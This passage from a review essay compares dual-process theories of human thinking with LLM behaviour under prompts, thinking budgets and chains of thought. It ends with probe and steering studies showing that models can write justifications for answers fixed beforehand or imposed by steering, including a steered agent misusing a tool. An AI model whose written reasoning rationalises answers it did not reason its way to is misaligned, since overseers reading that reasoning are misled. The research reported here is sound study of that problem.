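A more direct test is to ask people for an answer before they have had time to deliberate, and then ask again. Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced this two-response method in 2011. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, made it stricter and used it in four online experiments with 419 people. In the strictest experiment, a trial went like this:

1. Four dots appear in a three-by-three grid for two seconds, and the participant memorizes the pattern.
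2. The problem appears line by line. The first line might say that a study contains clowns and accountants, and the next that Person L is funny.
3. The last line gives the numbers, such as 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and asks which Person L is more likely to be. The participant has three seconds to click on an answer.
4. The participant rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
5. The same problem appears again, and the participant takes as long as they like over a second answer.
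6. The participant picks out the dot pattern from four options.

Remembering the dots occupies working memory, which Type 2 thinking needs. To set the time limit, Bago and De Neys had 52 other people just read the problems and click on any answer, which took them just under three seconds on average. The limit therefore left little time for anything but reading. Of the other three experiments, one used only the time limit, one used only the dots, and one used only an instruction to give the first answer that came to mind. Bago and De Neys discarded trials in which someone missed the deadline or picked the wrong pattern.

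Participants also judged syllogisms, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is believable but does not follow from the premises. The table gives the results, averaged over the four experiments, for problems on which the tempting answer was wrong.

| First answer | Second answer | Clowns and accountants | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
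| Correct | Correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the textbook account, people should start with the tempting answer and either keep it or correct it, so nearly all the results should fall into the first and third rows. Most did start and finish with the tempting answer, as the account predicts. But when the final answer was correct, the first answer was usually correct too. This happened in 74.8% of such trials for the problems about clowns and the like, and 87.6% for the syllogisms. The strictest experiment gave similar results, with a correct first answer in 127 of 168 such trials for the first kind of problem and 187 of 204 for the syllogisms.

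Since each problem had only two possible answers, some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys reject guessing as the explanation because people did far better on control problems, where the tempting answer was also the right one. But we can use the control problems to estimate roughly how much luck contributed. If people either took the tempting answer or guessed, they would get the main problems right as often as they got the control problems wrong, because both require guessing the answer that isn't tempting. First answers to the control problems were wrong about 8% of the time for the stereotypes and 23% for the syllogisms, while first answers to the main problems were right 33% and 46% of the time. By this estimate, luck could account for about a quarter of the correct first answers about stereotypes and half of those on the syllogisms. The finding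 still holds, but 87.6% probably overstates how often people saw the logic immediately.

A follow-up experiment shows how much depends on the details of the task. In *Rise and fall of conflicting intuitions during reasoning* (Bago and De Neys, 2017), some people saw the stereotype first and the numbers last, as in the trial above, and their accuracy rose from 30% to 42% when they had time to think. Others saw the same two sentences in the opposite order, and their accuracy fell from 32% to 24%. The order alone seemed to determine whether slow thinking corrected people's fast answers or made them worse.

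De Neys admits that no experiment of this kind can conclusively refute exclusivity. Dual-process theories don't specify how much time or memory deliberation requires, so a defender can always say that the participants managed to deliberate a little. His case therefore also relies on an argument about the other assumption.

### Deciding to think before having thought

In Kahneman's theory, System 1 answers by default and System 2 intervenes when something is wrong with the answer. A person therefore needs some way to notice the error. If they notice it by comparing System 1's answer to the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents", with System 2's answer, System 2 has already done the work that the comparison was supposed to trigger. De Neys calls this the switch problem.

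He considers several repairs. A low-effort form of System 2 could monitor System 1's answers. But if low effort is enough to find the right answer, the problem never needed hard thinking, and if it isn't enough, the monitor has nothing to compare the first answer with. Adding a third system to compare the answers doesn't help, because it too would have to wait for System 2's answer. The two systems could run side by side all the time, as in Sloman's theory, but people would then waste effort on easy problems, and the fast system's answer couldn't be trusted until the slow one had finished. Finally, people might switch only when someone tells them to. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain how people correct their own mistakes without being told.

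De Neys may dismiss low-effort monitoring too quickly, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In the bat-and-ball problem, adding the two prices shows that 10 cents is wrong without revealing the right answer. But something still has to prompt the person to add them.

His own solution is to give up exclusivity. System 1 produces both answers, each with a certain strength, and registers how close the two strengths are. With strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1, the uncertainty is

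U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|.

Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.7. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.3, then U is 0.5 and the person says "10 cents" without deliberating. If practice with similar puzzles has raised "5 cents" to 0.7, then U is 0.9 and the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation might weaken one answer or produce a new one by calculation. It might also only supply arguments for the answer the person already prefers.

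If both answers are present from the start, people who give the wrong one should show some sign of doubt. On many such problems, they are slower and less confident than on control versions, although some experimenters have not found this. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) used the two-response test with questions like the one about Moses and the Ark. Even in their first, hurried answers, people who missed the error were less confident than when they answered ordinary questions correctly.

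SOFAI's controller calls a slow solver when the fast one lacks confidence. It avoids the switch problem in a similar way, since it can decide without the slow solver's answer. What triggers the switch in people remains an open question. Cortial, Prado and Caparos consider whether emotion plays a part in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*.

De Neys's paper appeared with 34 commentaries, and not all the commentators were ready to abandon exclusivity. The philosopher Aliya Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, points out that producing an answer is different from choosing it. Intuition may produce both "10 cents" and "5 cents", as De Neys's solution requires, even if one of them still tends to be chosen only when the person deliberates. She proposes saying only that an answer is *more likely* to be selected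 by intuition or by deliberation. She argues that researchers need this kind of classification to compare the two processes, for example by looking for differences in brain activity.

Dewey's version fits the main experiments better than strict exclusivity does, since people who changed their answers to the problems about clowns and accountants moved to the correct answer about three times as often as away from it. But in the follow-up, when the stereotype came last, people moved away from the correct answer more than twice as often as towards it. Even a claim about likelihood therefore has to include the conditions under which it holds, and Dewey specifies them by making the classification depend on how noticeable the correct answer is.

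### When more thinking doesn't help

Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, argue that deliberation corrects wrong first answers less often than the popular theory suggests. Telling people to stop and think improves their answers only slightly. Paying them for correct answers, even with very large sums, helps little and sometimes makes their answers worse. The people most prone to the tempting error gain the least from extra time.

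The last claim comes from *Thinking in Vain*, a 2026 preprint that pools data from 2,428 people. It explains the pattern with a model in which a person gathers evidence for each answer until one answer has enough. In a separate experiment, the stereotype influenced most participants far more than the numbers did. When such a person takes longer to answer, they mainly gather more evidence for the stereotypical answer. Similarly, drawing more samples from a language model for a majority vote mainly adds votes for the answer it already produces most often.

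The pooled data do not conclusively support this explanation. If participants chose how long to think, those who found the problem hardest may have taken longest, which would hide some of the benefit of thinking. But simply telling people to slow down also has only a weak effect, which suggests that extra thinking time does little to make up for not knowing which information matters.

### One kind of thinking, or many

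De Neys says his criticisms apply equally whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. Other psychologists think that question is the one that matters. Evans and Stanovich quote Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul, who wrote in 2009 that two-system theories "lack conceptual clarity" and lack sufficient evidence. Keren and Schul mainly argue that the features on the standard lists don't reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules. On their view, someone who picks the clown because Person L is funny applies a rule, and so does someone who relies on the numbers.

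In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh make the argument about features most sharply. They consider whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They say that nobody has shown these features to correlate, that there are good reasons to think they don't, and that the features are incoherent. A skilled typist, for instance, intends to type and can stop at will, which suggests Type 2, but types with little effort and without attending to each finger, which suggests Type 1. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, but a theory of two types allows only two. Melnikoff and Bargh conclude that psychologists should abandon the division.

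Evans and Stanovich had already answered that only the defining features have to hold. They conceded that grouping many different theories together "seemed a good idea at the time" and caused confusion. But they regarded the demand that all the listed features always occur together as a straw man. In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), they joined Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues in making the point more strongly, writing that a dual-process theory could consist of a single distinction with no other features.

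Melnikoff and Bargh replied that such a theory would predict nothing, because researchers can't use a feature that correlates with no others to infer anything else about a process. They also quoted their opponents' papers, including *Fast logic?*, which still describe Type 1 thinking as fast, autonomous and unconscious in a single sentence.

This reply works against the claim that one distinction would be enough, but not against the theory that Evans and Stanovich defended in 2013. If Type 2 thinking by definition requires working memory, a memory task should disrupt it and spare Type 1 thinking. Bago and De Neys effectively tested this in their dots-only experiment. People who had to remember the pattern gave correct first answers to 38% of the stereotype problems and 49% of the syllogisms, compared with 30% and 39% for people without a memory task. So either these correct answers came from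 Type 1 thinking, or remembering four dots is too easy to disrupt Type 2 thinking. In both cases, the definition led to a prediction that an experiment could contradict, namely that correct answers to such problems need Type 2 thinking.

Some newer studies compare detailed models of how people decide. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose between two stocks, 60 times each, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy they could see. They told half the participants to decide quickly and intuitively, and the other half to reflect and take their time. The reflective group took an average of 9.2 seconds per choice and chose the better stock 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group.

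The researchers then tested which of several strategies best explained each person's choices, speed and confidence. In one strategy, people weigh the experts' predictions step by step and add them up. In another, stocks and experts form a network and strengthen or weaken one another simultaneously until the network settles on a choice. The network best explained 59% of the participants, and the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. People also decided faster when one stock was clearly better, which fits the network, whereas adding up four predictions should take equally long regardless of what the predictions were.

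This is good evidence that asking people to reflect need not change how they think, but weaker evidence that there is only one way to think. The share of people who seemed to weigh and add was 24% in the intuitive group and 33% in the reflective one, as a two-process theorist would expect, and a sample this size could easily miss a real difference. The task also didn't require a calculation like 17 × 24. Forst and Glöckner say their results don't rule out a separate kind of process. *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making* (2023), one of the commentaries on De Neys, goes further than they do and finds little justification for keeping the distinction between intuition and deliberation.

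### Which theory a model would have to match

Anyone who says that a language model thinks like a person therefore has to specify which theory of human thinking they mean, because the theories differ on what would make the claim true.

| Theory of human thinking | What a model would have to do to match it |
|---|---|
| Textbook version | Give the tempting wrong answer at once, and correct it by reasoning |
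| Evans and Stanovich | Depend on a limited working memory for some tasks and not others, and keep suppositions apart from what it treats as true |
| De Neys | Have both answers available at once, and reason when they are about equally strong |
| One process, as in Forst and Glöckner | Work the same way with and without written reasoning, apart from changes of degree |

A model can fail one of these tests and pass another. When Hagendorff and colleagues stopped ChatGPT-4 from writing out any steps, it still answered most of their reflection problems correctly. This is evidence that the model is unlike the textbook reasoner, who needs System 2 to solve such problems, but it is what one would expect from De Neys's reasoner after enough practice.

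The revised theory is also easier to match, so a match is less impressive. Researchers can attribute a correct quick answer to a stronger logical intuition and a wrong one to a stronger tempting intuition. They have to measure the two strengths separately to avoid explaining every result after the fact. In people, they rely on indirect signs such as confidence and response time, but in a language model they can often read the probability of each answer before any reasoning begins. If "5" has a probability of 0.6 and "10" a probability of 0.4, treating these as strengths gives U = 0.8. At 0.95 and 0.05, U is 0.1. A model that resembled De Neys's reasoner would reason at length in the first case and answer at once in the second, without a user's setting or an outside router making the decision.

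Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of thinking from modes. Modes are styles of Type 2 thinking, such as more or less careful thinking, and they vary by degree. A thinking budget that runs from low to high looks more like a choice of mode than of type. So if a model answers better on "high" than on "low", the improvement is not evidence of two types, even under Evans and Stanovich's theory, which defends them.

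## Do the labels predict what prompts and thinking budgets do?

If a prompt or a thinking budget gives a language model something like System 2, it should reduce the errors that deliberation is supposed to correct in people. Researchers can test this by changing the prompt or the budget and counting the errors. The ChatGPT models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested solved most reflection problems, such as the bat and ball, without writing any steps, so these problems leave few errors to count. Later studies have therefore turned to stereotypes and to the biases that people show in everyday decisions.

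### Asking for slow and thoughtful answers

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Prompting Techniques for Reducing Social Bias in LLMs*, tried to produce the two systems by describing them in prompts. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, sentences with a blank to fill, such as "The majority of Hispanic people in the US are BLANK". The options for this sentence were "hardworking", "undocumented" (counted as the stereotypical answer) and "swamp" (irrelevant). The sentences covered nine kinds of social bias, including age, beauty, gender, nationality, race and religion.

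The study compared 12 prompts. The "System 1" prompt starts with "You answer questions quickly." The "System 2" prompt starts with "You answer questions slowly and thoughtfully. Your answers are effortful and reliable." Other prompts ask for step-by-step thinking, or tell the model to act as a person or a machine that answers in one of these ways.

On average, the models gave fewer stereotypical answers with the System 2 prompt than with the System 1 prompt. The gap widened when the prompts described a person and stayed about the same when they described a machine. The best of the 12 prompts, which described a slow, thoughtful person who thinks step by step, lowered the share of stereotypical answers by about five percentage points compared with a plain request to fill in the blank.

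Kamruzzaman and Kim then tried six more prompts that told the model not to rely on stereotypes. The best one on average lowered the share by about seven points. It described a person whose answers are always unbiased and didn't mention speed or thought. Results differed a good deal between models, as these three show.

| Model | Stereotypical answers, plain prompt | Slow, thoughtful person | Unbiased person | Unbiased person who is also slow and thinks step by step |
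|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | −2.4 points | −10.1 points | −7.2 points |
| Gemma 3 | 53.5% | −3.6 points | −3.0 points | −3.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 55.2% | −11.5 points | −15.2 points | −18.2 points |

Kamruzzaman and Kim say in a footnote that they want the model to write what a person using System 1 or System 2 would write, and that they are not testing whether models themselves have these processes. Their results fit well with the model imitating such people. In ordinary writing, people described as thoughtful probably say fewer prejudiced things than people described as hasty, and a model that has learned this can imitate either. Imitation would also explain why the gap grew when the prompt mentioned a person.

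The prompts asked for a word from the list, and the sample replies in the paper are single words, which take about as many forward passes whether the prompt asks for quick or slow thinking. This makes it less likely that the results come from a change in how the model reaches its answer, such as working through the options first. The System 2 prompt also asks for "reliable" answers, which is a request for quality as well as effort. The plain prompt produced more stereotypical answers than the System 1 prompt, which is odd if telling a model to be quick makes it more automatic.

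*"Thinking" Fair and Slow* (Furniturewala, Jandial and colleagues, 2024) also reports less social bias with more elaborate System 2 prompts, and imitation could explain some of that too. Researchers could test this with a prompt that describes a slow, thoughtful person who is prejudiced. A model that imitates the description should give more stereotypical answers, while a model that has started to deliberate might still give fewer.

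Switching on a model's reasoning is a cleaner test, because the prompt doesn't have to describe a careful person. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) had models pair each word in a list with one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia". The bias score was the share of career words paired with Ben plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model paired every word stereotypically.

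Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score over 15 stereotypes from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, though these are different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely changed with reasoning, and Llama 3.3's barely changed when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

If reasoning works against automatic associations in general, it should also weaken associations that have nothing to do with social groups. Apsel and Jones tested words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear near positive or negative words. "Restore" tends to occur near words like "peace" and "health", and "cause" near words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations comparably. The most likely explanation is that developers train models to avoid stereotypes, and reasoning gives that training more opportunity to affect the answer. People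 may similarly use deliberation to act on values they already hold. But they also rate "cause" as neutral when asked, so a general System 2 should have corrected both kinds of association.

### Thirty decisions at four thinking limits

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied the thinking budget itself. The study uses 30 decision scenarios for managers, five for each of six biases, drawn from the 30,000 tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Each scenario has a control version and a version designed to trigger the bias, for example by mentioning a number that might act as an anchor. The model answers on a scale of 7 or 11 numbered options, ten times for each version. The bias score is

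s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_C is the average answer to the control version, μ_T the average answer to the other version, and *n* the number of options. The factor *k* is 1 or −1 and makes the score positive when the answer moves the way people's answers do. Suppose a model's average answer on an 11-point scale is 4.0 in the control version and 5.6 with a high anchor (invented figures). The score is then 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

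Kraishan tested seven models from four families, pairing reasoning models with non-reasoning versions or relatives, and made 12,350 calls in all. The reasoning models ran with thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Their average token use had little relation to these limits.

| Thinking limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
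| None allowed | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 tokens | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 tokens | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 tokens | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its limits but never came near the higher ones. The service that passed on the requests converted GPT-5.1's three positive limits into an effort level, and the model thought for about the same length each time. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept thinking even when the limit was zero, so Kraishan excluded those replies and used non-reasoning models from the same families for comparison. The highest limit was eight times the lowest positive one, but that does not mean all four models deliberated eight times as much.

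Kraishan compared the models by the size of each score, ignoring its sign. The reasoning models scored 0.031 higher than their counterparts, or about a third of a step on an 11-point scale. If reasoning made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 16% of the time (p = .157). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, which is consistent with a modest increase in bias but only a very small decrease. No model's scores reliably shrank as it used more tokens.

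This looks like a clear failure for the analogy, but the signs of the scores complicate it.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Adjust an estimate towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 |
| Availability | Judge things more likely if they come to mind easily | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | Keep investing in a failing plan because they chose it | −0.070 |
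| Confirmation bias | Prefer evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcome sounds like a gain or a loss | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Give a loss more weight than an equal gain | −0.586 |

Only anchoring went in the human direction. Availability was close to zero, and the other four leaned the opposite way in all seven models, though with so few scenarios only the framing reversal is statistically reliable. The analogy predicts that deliberation will weaken human errors, but most of those errors were missing here from the start. Kraishan suggests that a model that simply picks the option with the higher expected value would produce the loss aversion result. If so, a larger score could mean better reasoning, yet the main comparison counts it as more bias.

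Anchoring is therefore the fair test, and the analogy predicts the results poorly. The anchor shifted estimates in every model, with average scores from 0.11 to 0.20, and its effect did not reliably decline as the models used more thinking tokens.

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, by 0.015 on average, or roughly a tenth of the anchoring effect. The result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .057). Five scenarios can't settle much, since all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. Kraishan contrasts this small improvement with longer thinking, which showed none, but the tests of longer thinking could easily have missed an effect of that size. The instruction is easy enough to use that it merits a larger trial.

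The small number of scenarios also limits the other results. Claude and GPT-5.1 are the only models Kraishan could compare with and without thinking, and both reasoned only briefly, with no model averaging more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, which might use longer reasoning differently.

The analogy's predictions also depend on how well human deliberation works. Beucler and De Neys report that telling people to stop and think improves their answers only slightly. Kraishan's results are evidence against a model having the System 2 of the popular theory, which reliably corrects hasty judgments. But if human deliberation is less reliable than that, the results might be quite similar to human behavior.

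### Why framing might be easier to correct than anchoring

Other studies have found that reasoning models resist framing. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gave 45 models multiple-choice decisions that tested for eight biases, and measured resistance as the share of answers that did not show the bias. The reasoning models in the table are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1.

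| Family and size | Framing: ordinary model | Framing: reasoning model | Anchoring: ordinary model | Anchoring: reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

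Knipper and colleagues found that resistance to framing rose sharply in four of the five pairs, but resistance to anchoring barely changed, and there was no comparable improvement on the other biases. A general System 2 should have helped with more than one bias.

Their own example of framing suggests a simpler explanation. A patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. A model that writes 100 − 11 = 89 can compare 89% with 83% and pick the first surgeon. An anchor has no equivalent calculation that removes it, but if the test questions resemble this one, a chain of thought lets the model remove the frame with a single subtraction.

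Reasoning may also help where no calculation reveals a right answer. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used versions of a classic problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People tend to take the sure option when the question is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about deaths. The six models, answering immediately, showed the same tendency. They chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the problem was worded in terms of deaths, and GPT-4.1's rate fell from 100% to 38%. The paper also cites a study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which, as the analogy predicts, this kind of framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

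This result is hard to reconcile with Kraishan's finding that framing moved models in the opposite direction from people. Both studies include a Qwen3 model, so the models' age can't be the only reason for the difference. Whether a model shows a human-like framing effect seems to depend heavily on the scenarios.

Framing effects can also weaken without any reasoning. The six models usually became less sensitive to the wording when they first read more about the options, but most of the added details counted against the gamble, which may explain part of the change. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that stating a probability as a gain or a loss changed the category of advice in 32% of matched sets of high-stakes questions. Putting the probability into a standard form substantially reduced these changes. As with restating an anchor, changing the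 form of the information made a difference without a longer thinking budget.

For anchoring, a model's confidence before it sees the anchor is a useful predictor. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, asked six small models factual questions such as how old Gandhi was when he died. Some prompts began with an irrelevant sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64, or on 79. The researchers read off the probability of each of nine possible answers, with no written reasoning, and measured how much probability the anchor moved from some answers to others:

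shift = ½ × Σ |P(answer without anchor) − P(answer with anchor)|.

The anchor shifted the model's probabilities less when the model already strongly favored one answer, whether or not that answer was right. Owusu and Feldman note that people are also easier to anchor when they are unsure. High anchors had more effect than low ones.

This could explain why more thinking did so little in Kraishan's study. A model that recalls when Gandhi was born and died can work out his age at death and ignore the slot machine. Many of a manager's estimates can't be calculated this way, so a model may think for a long time without becoming more confident. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could measure a model's confidence before and after it reasons, and check whether anchoring declines only on the questions where confidence rises.

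### Preselected products and customer ratings

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific prediction of the analogy on AI shopping agents, models that operate a web browser for a user. In a simulated grocery store, 3,600 agents each chose between two products in each of six categories, such as bread and coffee. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high.

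For some agents, the store used a nudge, a design feature that steers choices without removing any options. One kind was a default, with one product already selected. Psychologists class defaults as Type 1 nudges because accepting one takes no thought. The other kind was a label marking one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. This is a Type 2 nudge, which works only if the shopper considers the information. Halimeh and colleagues predicted that reasoning would weaken the effect of the default and strengthen the effect of the label.

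Both predictions were correct on average. With reasoning on high, the share of choices that followed the default fell from 92% to 86%, but the share that followed the label rose from 96% to 98%, so reasoning did not make the agents harder to influence in general. Without a nudge, each share would be 50%.

However, the two effects appeared mainly in different models, which the averages hide. Reasoning weakened the default's effect mostly in the larger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, kept the default 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. Reasoning strengthened the label's effect mostly in the smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which followed the label 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. The larger GPT-5.4 showed no such increase. Some models had little room to change, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed the label every time with or without reasoning.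 The averages therefore overstate the study's support for the idea that each model has two systems that respond to different nudges.

The nudges also differ in a way unrelated to the two systems. A customer rating gives information about a product that a shopper with no stated preferences has good reason to use, while a default gives no such information. A model that writes about the options before choosing will probably make more use of any relevant information on the page, and that alone would produce the pattern. To separate the explanations, researchers could add a label that takes some thought to understand but is plainly irrelevant. If reasoning makes models follow that label too, the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 nudges helps explain the pattern.

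Although the theory is about people, the evidence for it is weaker in people than in the models. In the original human experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking were only slightly and inconsistently less likely to accept the default.

### Tasks where thinking does harm

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues started from six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They predicted that step-by-step reasoning would hurt models only on the tasks where they thought models would share the limitation that hurts people. The results below are for GPT-4o, one of several models they tested.

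| Task | Harm predicted? | GPT-4o with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden pattern | Yes | Accuracy fell from 94% to 63% |
| Recognizing a face | Yes | Accuracy fell from 64% to 51% |
| Learning labels for vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | Yes | Needed 12.5 rounds instead of 2.9 |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | No | Accuracy rose from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences |
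| Judging how much water a tilted cup needs | No | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | No | Rose from 80% to 87% when one was clearly best, with little change otherwise |

The vehicle task is the most revealing because the model went wrong in the same way as people. One feature predicted the right label for 80% of the vehicles, but each vehicle also had a unique color, so a learner could memorize the label for each color. People who have to explain their choices tend to look for a general rule and get the exceptions wrong. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got every label right by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score the 80% rule would give, even though its prompt contained the correct answers from earlier rounds.

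A lack of serial depth can't explain this, because the model did worse when the chain gave it more steps. The cause must involve what the model wrote. It may have learned from human writing that explanations should state general rules, and so acquired the weakness that comes with explaining things that way.

Research on people led Liu and colleagues to these tasks, but that research alone would have correctly predicted the results of only three of the six. They also needed to know something about language models. In the apartment study, for example, people saw 48 statements for one second each and had to choose from memory. The models had all the statements available, so Liu and colleagues saw no reason to expect the same difficulty. They acknowledge that different versions of the last three tasks might have shown harm, and say that their results are no reason to regard models as human.

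The models in that study are old, but some newer ones also do worse with more thinking. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what someone means in a social situation but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model went from a correct first answer to a wrong one as it reasoned. These findings would support the analogy if people made the same mistakes when they stopped to think about these questions. Testing that would need a separate experiment.

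*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned at length on questions about what other people believe or intend. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused at least some of them. Part of the correlation could also arise because models write more when a question is hard.

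## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Comparing a model's errors with and without a chain of thought shows whether the chain helps on average, but not whether it produced the answer to a given question. The answer may have been determined before the model wrote the chain. To check, researchers try to find out which answer the model was already likely to give before it finished writing.

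### How to examine an unfinished answer

Researchers have three main methods: probes, forced early answers and activation steering.

At each token, every layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as the answer the model will eventually give. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for yes-or-no questions by simple subtraction. They recorded the activations at the last token before the chain of thought. Then they took the average for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

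w = μ_yes − μ_no.

If the activations for a new question point in the direction *w*, the probe predicts "yes". The usual measure of its success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that predicts the answer, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also be detecting a feature of the question that correlates with the answer.

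Forcing early answers shows how a model's answer develops, without the need for a classifier. The experimenter cuts the chain off after a sentence, adds the marker that ends the thinking and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records how the model continues. This is repeated after every sentence. However, the interruption may cause the model to settle a question that it would otherwise have left open.

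Steering tests whether the direction *w* can influence the answer. The experimenter adds a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the answer changes. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disrupt a model, and a model reduced to guessing will change about half of its yes-or-no answers. A fair test therefore also tries equally large vectors in unrelated directions. If adding *w* changes more answers than adding those does, the direction can influence the answer, though the chain of thought may influence it too.

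### Answers that are readable before the first word

Cox and colleagues tested five small models on four kinds of question. These are the results for the largest, Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | AUC of the probe before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 90% | 89% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 78% | 89% | 0.956 |
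| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where the chain of thought helped least. Logical deduction answers were the hardest to predict in all five models, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.88, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

When the researchers replaced the chain with an ellipsis, most models kept most of their answers. The main exception was Gemma 2 9B, which changed 52% of the sports answers it had got right, even though the probe had predicted its sports answers very well. So a probe may detect information that the model can't use to answer without its chain, although the ellipsis itself may also have disrupted the model's answers.

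The anachronism questions show that a model can have an answer early and still be influenced by what it writes. The models' own chains barely helped them on these questions, but a chain with a planted mistake changed more than half of the answers in every model.

Steering along *w* changed more answers than steering in unrelated directions, most clearly in the two largest models. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. In others, it stated true premises but gave an answer that didn't follow from them. The models could evidently write a justification for an answer that the experimenters had imposed. However, when Cox and colleagues repeated the test on a reasoning model, neither kind of steering changed many answers.

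*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call an outside tool such as a weather service. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were nearly perfect by its end. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

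Steering at the strongest setting changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the steering pushed. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one case, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play the song. When steered towards using tools, it reasoned that the user must have wanted the volume function, and set the volume to 100.

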